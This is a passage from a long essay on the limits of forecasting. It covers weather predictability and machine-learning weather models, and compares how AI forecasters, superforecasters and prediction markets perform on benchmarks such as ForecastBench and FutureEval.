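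*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) turns this logic into a method. In its example, a program gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the program can't tell which are which. One doctor's verdict per scan can't separate these cases, because both produce an even split. But if two doctors judge each scan independently, they will sometimes disagree about ambiguous scans and will agree about clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two verdicts per scan are enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when uncertainty is measured with the Brier score.

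*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers from two experts to the same question. The model predicts one answer and may look at the other. If the model is well calibrated, looking improves its prediction only when it lacks knowledge. In the shipping case, if chance decides how a voyage ends, an overseer who learned the outcome of one voyage would still say 80% for its repeat. If hidden facts decide it, the overseer would switch to 100% or 0%.

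But many outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health, and a strike is another. Pairing different voyages that look alike would not help the manufacturer tell the two worlds apart. Two voyages to congested ports end differently 32% of the time in both worlds, because the hidden facts differ from one voyage to the next.

Even in a true replay, how much the outcomes vary depends on what the experimenter keeps the same. Music Lab used the same songs in each run but different listeners. At the other extreme, an exact copy of a deterministic world would repeat perfectly, even if no instrument could measure its starting state well enough to predict it.

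A useful replay holds fixed everything a forecaster could know and varies the rest. If the starting states differ by as much as today's measurement errors, the replays show how well a perfect model could forecast with today's data. To find the intrinsic limit, the experimenter has to shrink those differences further and further and see whether the forecasts keep improving. For anything as large as an ocean or an economy, this can be done only in a simulation, so the answer again depends on whether the simulation is as predictable as the world.

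## Weather as a test of the two limits

Meteorologists can estimate both limits in days, using decades of scored forecasts for the practical limit and detailed simulations of the atmosphere for the intrinsic limit. They run these simulations repeatedly with smaller and smaller differences in the starting conditions.

### Ten days and two weeks

The standard score for real forecasts uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up, because the flow there steers the weather below. Forecasters correlate the predicted departures from the seasonal normal height with the observed departures across the map. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and by convention a forecast stops being useful when the correlation falls below 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that the best forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) stayed useful for 7 days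 in the late 1980s and for about 10 by 2019.

The estimate of the intrinsic limit comes from comparing runs of ECMWF's model with each other, using ten 20-day runs from each of six dates in winter and summer. When the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement errors, the runs took 10 to 12 days to become as different as randomly chosen weather for the season. When the starting differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 or 15 days.

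They described the growth of the difference with a simple equation:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference as a share of its maximum, and $a$ is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems. The term $b$ represents errors that feed in from small-scale processes such as thunderclouds, however accurate the start. Solving the equation for a start with almost no error gives the time until $\varepsilon$ reaches a tolerance $\Delta$:

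$$T = \frac{1}{a+b}\,\ln\frac{a\Delta + b}{b\,(1-\Delta)}$$

This time is finite whenever $b$ is above zero, but would have no bound if $b$ were zero, as in Lorenz's 1963 model. With the values Zhang and colleagues fitted to their simulations, shrinking the starting error to a ten-billionth of the maximum would add perhaps hours to the gain from the tenfold improvement.

In *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) reached a similar figure with a different model. They took 12 real cases and reduced the starting uncertainty in steps from today's level to a thousandth of it. Perfecting the starting conditions added four or five days of predictability, and a 90% reduction in uncertainty achieved nearly all of that gain. Today's starting errors are large enough to grow directly in large weather systems. Once they are about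 90% smaller, most of the growth begins in clouds, where condensing water releases heat.

The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, features smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in under 3 days, those smaller than 400 km in under 5, and those smaller than 1,000 km in under 10. On the day the manufacturer books its container, a future forecaster might therefore foresee that a large storm system will cross the coast on day 12, but could not foresee the hour when gusts will close the port.

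Both studies assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Two meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method of Zhang and colleagues, partly because of model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit. That is true by definition, since the intrinsic limit assumes a perfect model, but researchers have to estimate it with an imperfect one. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues ran one pair of 10-day simulations on an American model with a finer grid, and the errors grew at about the same rate. They add that still finer models would probably show faster growth, which would make the two-week estimate slightly optimistic.

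### Forecasting without the equations

A physics-based model solves equations for the motion of air. Most machine-learning weather models contain no such equations. They are neural networks that take the state of the global atmosphere, $\mathbf{x}(t)$, and output its state some hours later:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t))$$

The time step $\Delta t$ is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere from observations and a physics-based model. They adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the network's one-step predictions as accurate as possible. To forecast ten days ahead in 6-hour steps, they run the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

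*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have beaten the best physics-based ones at lead times of up to 10 days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Weather services now use them in daily forecasting, and *AICON* (2026) describes one operational global model. At least the earlier models improved accuracy more than they extended the range of useful forecasts. Pangu-Weather, which in 2023 was the first to narrowly outperform ECMWF's physics-based model, gives useful forecasts for a little over nine days.

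Hassanzadeh and colleagues count unprecedented weather extremes among the known failures of machine-learning models. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) reports that machine-learning models that produce a range of possible outcomes now do better than physics-based ones on record-breaking heat.

### A better start, found afterwards

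A neural network is a chain of simple operations, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any input or parameter would alter the final error. Developers normally use the results, called gradients, to adjust the network's parameters. P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, of the University of Washington, instead kept the network fixed and used gradients to adjust the starting weather conditions.

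In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, they worked with GraphCast, a model that steps forward 6 hours at a time on a grid of one degree. They began with the ERA5 state for a given date, made a two-day forecast and measured its error $\mathcal{L}$ against the weather that followed. They then nudged the starting state in the direction that reduced the error:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{old}})$$

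where $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. After 100 rounds they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the improved start. Growing the forecast gradually kept the search manageable, because the gradients become hard to follow over long periods.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, with forecasts of up to 14 days. At ten days the average error fell by 86%, and even the least successful case improved by 77%. For 61 of the dates they extended the search to 32 days. These forecasts had about as much error at day 15 as ordinary ones had at day 5. The extended forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and some skill remained statistically detectable to day 33.

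Vonich and Hakim call this an existence proof. They think the most natural explanation for starting states that lead to such long accurate forecasts is that the real atmosphere is predictable for at least that long at large scales.

### What hindsight can prove

The search used the later weather to find the starting state, so its result is not a forecast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot find such starting states in real time. The problem is also one of principle, because a chaotic model can reproduce even purely random outcomes if someone picks its starting state after seeing them.

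A simple model doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. Values of at least 0.5 count as heads and lower values as tails. Starting from 0.625, the model produces 0.625, 0.25 and 0.5, or heads, tails, heads. For any record of 30 coin tosses, some starting number reproduces all 30, because each toss fixes one more of its binary digits, but nobody could have used this model to predict the tosses.

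Vonich and Hakim define the limit of predictability as the lead time beyond which adjusting a forecast's initial conditions no longer reduces its error. By that definition, the coin tosses would be predictable at any lead time. But the intrinsic limit is usually understood to concern what a forecaster could know beforehand.

GraphCast is far less flexible than the coin model. The 32-day search adjusted about 1.6 numbers for every 100 it tried to match. But successive weather maps are much alike, so the targets partly repeat one another. Longer forecasts also required finer adjustments. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was precise enough for the 14-day search, but the 32-day search required 64-bit numbers.

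That fits how errors grow in GraphCast, where a small difference doubles about once a day from day 3. By day 32 it would have grown by a factor of $2^{29}$, or more than 500 million. A 32-bit number can distinguish only about one part in 17 million, and even that is more precise than any instrument's measurements of the air.

A direct test would be to run the search on weather that never happened. A physics-based model can produce two quite different months of weather from almost the same start. If a small correction could make GraphCast match either month, its success in matching real weather would be little evidence of how predictable the atmosphere is.

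The corrections might also compensate for GraphCast's faults instead of making the starting conditions more accurate. Vonich and Hakim have some evidence that they do make them more accurate. The corrections were about as large as typical measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the circulation in which tropical air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average correction to every forecast's starting conditions reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

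Vonich and Hakim also gave the corrected starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. Its error fell by at most 21%, at day 4, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. It could use only part of the correction, because it takes in one starting time and GraphCast takes two. But they conclude that the corrections mix real improvements with fixes for GraphCast's own errors.

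Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens that doubt. They kept the ERA5 initial conditions unchanged and made small changes to GraphCast's parameters, fitted separately to each stretch of weather. The forecasts improved about as much as they had from changing the initial conditions. Many combinations of the two kinds of change worked equally well, so the improvement alone cannot show whether the initial conditions or the model caused the forecast errors.

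They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could change the starting conditions only if the change improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise it could change only GraphCast's parameters. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast with both kinds of correction improved about as much as before. The corrected starting conditions are therefore probably closer to the real atmosphere. But the check also relied on the weather that followed, so the method still depends on hindsight.

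### The missing butterfly effect

A long accurate run of GraphCast is also weak evidence about the atmosphere if errors grow differently in the two. In the physics-based simulations, smaller initial errors grow faster. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it makes the intrinsic limit finite.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grew as slowly as large ones in the model, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that weather is predictable without limit.

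*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) tested six machine-learning weather models, including GraphCast. It started each model several times from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty, and compared the results with those of ICON, a physics-based model. In ICON's most detailed version, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the six models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

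Pangu-Weather and a larger model, Aurora, showed no fast growth. GraphCast and three others showed some, but it was spread evenly over the globe and unrelated to rain. This growth came from rounding errors on the graphics processors that run these models. When Selz and Craig ran two of the four on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

They also varied the starting error over a wide range and measured how long the runs stayed within a fixed tolerance. ICON's time within tolerance levelled off at 12 to 13 days, while Pangu-Weather's kept rising with each reduction in the starting error. GraphCast's levelled off at about 15 days, but the rounding noise caused this.

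For these tests, each model had to produce a single forecast from a given start. One of the six, GenCast, normally draws many possible forecasts at random, so Selz and Craig fixed its random numbers. Chen and colleagues studied GenCast and three other models of that kind without removing the randomness, and these also failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. This evidence is limited, though, because at scales of about 400 km three of the four models began with differences already at their maximum. Only the fourth could have shown such growth, and it did not.

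The defect does little harm in daily forecasting. After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in every model that Selz and Craig tested, and today's forecasts start with errors so large that the early phase hardly matters. The defect matters much more when researchers use the models to find out how far ahead weather is predictable.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training networks to run backwards. They kept the same design and data but swapped the input and output, so the networks took today's weather and produced yesterday's.

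The backward network stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network, and neither showed the butterfly effect. The backward result is unexpected because friction and mixing continually smooth out differences in the air, as stirring spreads milk through coffee. Running the equations backward has to undo this mixing, so even the smallest error in the present state soon grows into an absurd past.

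To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a small artificial system called Lorenz 96. Eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and 256 smaller variables that change about ten times as fast represent processes such as clouds. They trained 12 networks of identical design, half to run forwards and half backwards. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received both sets, and their time steps ranged from one to ten steps of the program that solved the equations. The table compares the two extremes.

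| | Slow variables only, long time step | All variables, shortest time step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the slow variables | Accurate | About 7 times worse |
| Growth rate of errors in the slow variables | About an eighth of the true rate | Close to the true rate |
| Running backwards | Works | Blows up |
| Growth of very small errors | No faster than that of larger ones | Much faster, as in the butterfly effect |

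The networks that saw everything behaved more like the real system and forecast it less well.

Pangu-Weather has four versions, trained with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues could use it to look for the same pattern in real weather. They ran each version by itself and found that as the time step shrank from 24 hours to 1, small errors grew much faster and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

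The shorter range might have a simpler explanation. Each step adds error, and the 1-hour version needs 48 steps to reach day 2, while the 24-hour version reaches day 9 in nine. In *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Kieu (2024) trained small networks that either repeated a short step many times or jumped straight to the target date. The networks that made a single jump forecast better and further ahead. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the 1-hour version only to fill the gaps between longer steps.

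The Lorenz 96 experiments are partial evidence against this objection. Networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so taking many steps does not by itself produce the butterfly effect. For Pangu-Weather, nobody has separated the two causes of the shorter range. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour version has the real butterfly effect. Its errors did not necessarily grow fastest where it rained, and at the smallest scales it produced more variation than ERA5 contains.

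### Why less detail can give better forecasts

They attribute the skilful forecasts, the successful runs into the past and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining. Training data leave out small clouds, gusts and anything that happens between time steps. A network trained on such data learns how small-scale processes affect large weather systems on average. It does not simulate those processes, so its forecasts lack the rapid error growth that the processes cause.

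A model can reduce its error by predicting the average effect of details it can't observe. Suppose clouds too small to observe shift the pressure at some place up or down by a random amount with variance $v$. A model that simulates one plausible set of clouds adds its own random shift, unrelated to the real one, so its mean squared error is $2v$. A model that predicts the average shift has a mean squared error of only $v$. Users of physics-based models get a similar benefit by averaging many runs.

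Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. The errors in ERA5 are about 1,000 times as large as the differences in their experiments, so a network trained on it has no examples of how such small differences grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that their networks also failed to reproduce the butterfly effect when trained on a simulated climate, whose states are known exactly. That favours coarse-graining as the more general cause, though errors in ERA5 may still contribute.

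### The two-week limit

In these studies, the only forecasts useful beyond two weeks came from initial conditions that someone had chosen after seeing the weather. The two-week limit therefore stands, but it is a rough figure that depends on physics-based models. Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite give limits of 17 days for the middle latitudes and over 20 for the tropics, and averages of many runs can keep some skill for about 23 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies only to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, and that slow, planet-sized patterns are predictable for longer; those patterns do not include a storm on a particular day three weeks ahead.

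The missing butterfly effect does not show whether the limit is real. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the machine-learning models may be accurate without it, because small errors may affect large weather systems less than physicists think. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question, because the machine-learning models are inconsistent with known physics and with one another. If coarse-graining is the cause, the networks would lack the butterfly effect whether or not the atmosphere has it.

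The North Atlantic Oscillation suggests that physics-based models have been wrong about predictability before, so real-time forecasts would be the best evidence against the two-week limit. If daily forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold at day 20 for a whole year, the limit would be wrong, even if simulations supported it.

### Where nobody has equations

Machine-learning models forecast weather without solving its equations, but this doesn't show that the same approach would work for strikes, because ports and unions have no record comparable to the weather data. Equations helped to produce that data, since ERA5 uses a physics-based model to fill in what nobody observed. The data are also exceptionally rich, with forty years at 6-hour intervals giving about 58,000 states of the whole globe. Each state contains many weather systems that obey the same physics, so a network can learn about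 a rare storm in one region from similar storms in another.

The history of weather forecasting is still a reason to be careful about calling things unforeseeable. Before neural weather models, meteorologists had good arguments that nobody could forecast weather from past data alone, and one estimate was that doing so would require $10^{30}$ years of records. That estimate assumed the forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today's weather and see what happened next. Neural networks succeeded with 40 years of data because they don't need a match for the whole globe. The estimate applied only to one method, and the same might be true of a calculation that strikes are unpredictable.

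An overseer can also coarse-grain, by asking how often ballots in the industry have led to strikes instead of imagining every turn of a negotiation. But if the outcome depends on a few officials, this may leave out the details that decide it. Meteorologists can find out whether a coarse or a detailed description works better by scoring both on hundreds of dates, but a manufacturer with records of a few dozen ballots usually could not tell.

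## How close forecasters are to a ceiling on world events

Evidence for a limit on predicting elections, wars and strikes has to come from forecasters' records, which AI forecasters have made more informative. If the best human forecasters are already close to the intrinsic limit, AI systems should catch up with them and then level off, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about trained forecasters implies. If people are far from the limit, AI systems should pass them and keep improving. By the summer of 2026, the best systems had roughly caught up, and the two hypotheses predict different results from that point on.

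### Markets against simple models

Daniel Reeves argues that the AI systems may well level off. He relies on a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports results and box-office revenue. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and sells for 70 cents implies a probability of 70%.

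*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander's August 2026 reply to Reeves on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the markets beat the models by only 3% on sport and 6% on films. These percentages compare root-mean-squared errors. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, a 3% lead is about 6%, because $0.97^2 \approx 0.94$.

Traders have money at stake and can use any news they find. If their combined judgement adds so little to a formula, the formula may already be close to the best anyone can do, and most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

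Sport may be a special case, because leagues cap spending on players to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues tested this on American football by looking only at lopsided games, in which a team with a winning record met one with a losing record (37% of games). A baseline model had a typical error of 15.1 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used the teams' wins and losses and 13.0 for the best market. The market's lead over the better model was still under 4%.

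### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks the market's lead looks small because of what Reeves compares it with. Across all the games, adding the teams' records to a model that used only home advantage cut the error by 0.8 percentage points, and switching from the expanded model to the market cut it by another 0.4. The market's further gain was therefore half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens and the volume of web searches, which are enough to tell a blockbuster from a small independent film.

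He also argues that sport is designed to be hard to predict. Organisers put equally matched teams on a symmetrical field because nobody would watch a game whose result was certain. Even when the best team in a league plays the worst, the odds might be only 90 to 10, while the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month is far below 1%.

Sports markets improve on the Brier score of a constant 50% forecast by 0.04. Metaculus's professional forecasters, who answer mostly geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13, about three times as much, so the figure for sport can't be a general ceiling.

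Some of that difference may require no skill, however, since always forecasting 30% already gains 0.04 on a set of questions of which 30% resolve "yes". The comparison shows that no single ceiling applies to every subject, but it doesn't establish the ceiling for geopolitics. The 2010 study doesn't establish one for sport either, because traders in a market that adds little to a formula may have missed available information.

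Another result would favour Reeves if it held up. Alexander asked an AI coding tool to repeat the study with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, two much larger markets, and it reported almost the same small lead. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

### Three guesses at the room above

Alexander then estimates how good the best possible forecaster could be. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, a leading team called Samotsvety 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. For each estimate, or "anchor", he assumes that the gap between the best people and the best possible AI will be as large as some earlier advance.

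To make the scores concrete, he imagines a market priced at 50% and asks what probability the best possible AI would give, on average, to an event that does happen. The last column of the table adds how far the AI's forecasts would typically be from 50% if it were calibrated.

| Earlier advance | Best possible score | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
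| From simple model to prediction market | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

The last column follows from the definition of calibration. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities $f$ average 50%, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{event happens}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f]} = 0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

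An average of 54% therefore implies a variance of 0.02. A forecaster who said 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half would have that variance, and would score 0.23 compared with the market's 0.25. An average of 62% implies a score of 0.19. So even the lowest anchor allows for differences large enough to change many decisions.

The anchors are guesswork. Alexander calls some of the arithmetic behind them "napkin-math" and says it relied increasingly on AI. The chess anchor, which is especially loose, starts from the handicap the best programs can now give top players, about 2.4 pawns. It rounds this up to three, then converts pawns into forecasting points by comparing gaps between players with gaps between forecasters. Nothing in chess determines how predictable world events such as wars are. Alexander's own estimate is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond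 the best people.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters with 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from public statistics. One example in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

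In July 2026 the institute announced its main result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was 14 to 16% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

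Failing to find a difference does not show that the two are equal. The human forecasts are also old, an objection that Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, raised within weeks. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and frequent updating. The institute extrapolates from that round to later questions, and acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

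In a reanalysis in *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) adds that the 39 superforecasters' record on market questions covers only 57 resolved questions. Their Brier score on these was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

The same analysis raises a more serious problem for finding a ceiling. ForecastBench gives most entrants a ten-day-old market price with each market question. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored hardly better than a constant 50% forecast when they didn't see the price. Seeing it improved their scores greatly, but they would have scored even better by copying it.

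Forecasters who start from the same market price will end up with similar scores, close to the market's, whether or not the market is near the limit of what anyone could predict. Some AI systems appear to rely on prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market on such decisions, which would mean that the market's forecasts could have been improved.

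### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. AI forecasters ("bots") and professionals answer the same questions during the same months, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores below. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
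|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In the spring round, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 couldn't affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

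The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the rest, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but the two teams were nearly level. Combining forecasts must therefore have helped the bots more, which suggests that the individual bots' forecasts were noisier. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, while teams of 30 or more did worse because the extra bots were less skilled.

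These five rounds don't show AI forecasters levelling off. Nearly the whole gap between the bots and the professionals closed in under a year, after four rounds without clear progress that might have looked like a plateau in mid-2025. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and another contest, the Metaculus Cup. We will need later rounds to see whether they improve further.

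### Four models and a bookmaker

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on questions that none of them could have seen in training. About a day before each of the 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok received the same instructions, searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The paper compared these with probabilities calculated from betting odds.

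All four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. None beat the market over the whole tournament, but the best came close, with a Brier score of 0.471 to the market's 0.469. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and giving equal odds to all three results scores 0.667.

A difference of 0.002 over 104 matches is no evidence that the market was better. In the knockout rounds alone, three of the four models scored slightly better than the market, but they had an advantage because the odds for those rounds were opening prices, published before some of the news available to the models.

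The nearly equal scores of the four models and the market are weak evidence of a ceiling, because the five forecasts do not appear to be independent. The models' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and three of the four models often cited betting odds in their reasoning. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly restating the market price.

All five models also made the same mistake in eight matches, backing a favourite that failed to win, as when Norway beat Brazil. The models' most common explanation for their wrong picks was that they had overlooked how well the weaker team defended. Ding and colleagues suggest that future systems should give less weight to a favourite's reputation when it faces a weaker team that defends well.

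That lesson may be hindsight, because favourites won more often than their odds implied over the whole tournament. Those priced near 62%, for example, won 78% of the time, so trusting all favourites less would have made the forecasts worse. One tournament is too short to tell whether the market and the models shared a bias against favourites or there were fewer upsets than usual.

### A million questions

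The largest study so far, from Tel Aviv University, analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subjects over ten years, at lead times from hours to years. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in October 2026, after circulating it as *The knowability of the future*.

Overall, events with a forecast of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time. A forecaster can do better than this, contrary to Tabarrok's (2026) "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, because calibration is only one part of accuracy. As Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, a market that priced every team at 50% in a sport without draws would also be calibrated.

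NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that forecasts were already calibrated (good reliability, in Brier score terms) a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information was still to come. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't (better resolution).

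However, this finding is stated as a share of a contract's life, so it doesn't give a horizon in days like the one for weather. After the first quarter of its life, a four-day contract has three days left and a four-year contract has three years.

Dominus's figures give a rough idea of how much market forecasts improve over a fixed interval. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.084 on the day the institute compiled the questions and 0.077 ten days later, so the news in between removed about 9% of the error. But about half of the test's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so many of them had little error to remove.

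Dickerson and colleagues interpret early calibration as a sign that the future is "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". This describes the odds fairly, but early calibration does not establish an upper limit on how well anyone could forecast, because a forecaster who quotes base rates is calibrated at any lead time.

In the more detailed results, the platforms overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events connected with elections. Forecasters who know that an error runs in the same direction across many questions can correct for it, so the crowd was not at the intrinsic limit on these subjects, although the gap may be small.

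*AIA Forecaster* (2025) also suggests that forecasts can be more accurate than the market's. The AI system it describes was less accurate than the market consensus on a set of heavily traded questions, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. Some of the market's errors were therefore avoidable, whether the combination helped by adding information that traders had missed or by averaging out some of the market's noise.

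### Why a tie fits both a ceiling and a blind spot

Suppose AI systems and superforecasters settle at the same score and give nearly the same probabilities. If both had reached the intrinsic limit, they would have to agree, because each would state the true probability. They would also get the same bad score if, for example, both put a strike at 20% and it happened.

Forecasters who share a blind spot, like the three overseers who had not heard of the strike ballot, would produce the same pattern. AI systems are prone to shared blind spots because they learn from what people have written, search the same news and often see the same prices.

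High correlations between models' errors therefore can't establish how close forecasters are to the ceiling. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on events after the Claude models' training data ended. On the later events, four versions of Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, and newer versions did not score significantly better than older ones.

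The models had only the question and what they remembered from training, so this apparent plateau may show the limit of forecasting from memory, consistent with Yan and Rahal's argument about "unpredictable from this information." Li and colleagues acknowledge that without a comparison to market prices or experts, they can't say how much better a forecaster could have done.

AI progress is the best candidate for a real blind spot. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did so within months. One such error could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. Some experts still dispute that there is a pattern to explain.

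The two sets of findings on technology also show opposite errors. The platforms in the *PNAS* study overestimated the chance of technological events in general, but a forecaster who lowered every technology forecast to correct for this would have done even worse on AI. Removing an avoidable error can therefore require knowing exactly which questions it affects.

### Results that would separate the two

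The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. If AI systems clearly beat people who answer the same questions at the same time, in teams and free to revise their forecasts, that would show people were not at the ceiling, but another tie would be much less conclusive.

Scores in the spring FutureEval round varied so much from one question to the next that a true lead of 1.25 points would need about 840 shared questions to reach two standard errors, more than eight times as many as the round had. A slow improvement beyond the human level could therefore look like a plateau for several rounds.

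Researchers would learn more by changing what information the forecasters can see. They could hide market prices from some AI systems and give others local reporting or specialist databases. If all the systems still gave nearly the same probabilities, a ceiling would become more likely. If those with better sources were more accurate, the earlier plateau would have come from the information the forecasters had been using.

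Researchers could also look for patterns in the errors. They might adjust new forecasts for the biases that Dickerson and colleagues found and see whether accuracy improves. At the intrinsic limit, no correction based on what was known at the time could reliably improve accuracy. Similarly, if combining the market's forecast with a good AI system's consistently improves accuracy, the market is still making avoidable errors.

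Even if every such attempt failed, a shared blind spot could remain. Only replays would rule that out, and replays require a simulation such as the strategy game Freeciv, which the institute already uses to test AI forecasters.

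## Judging an action's expected value instead of its result

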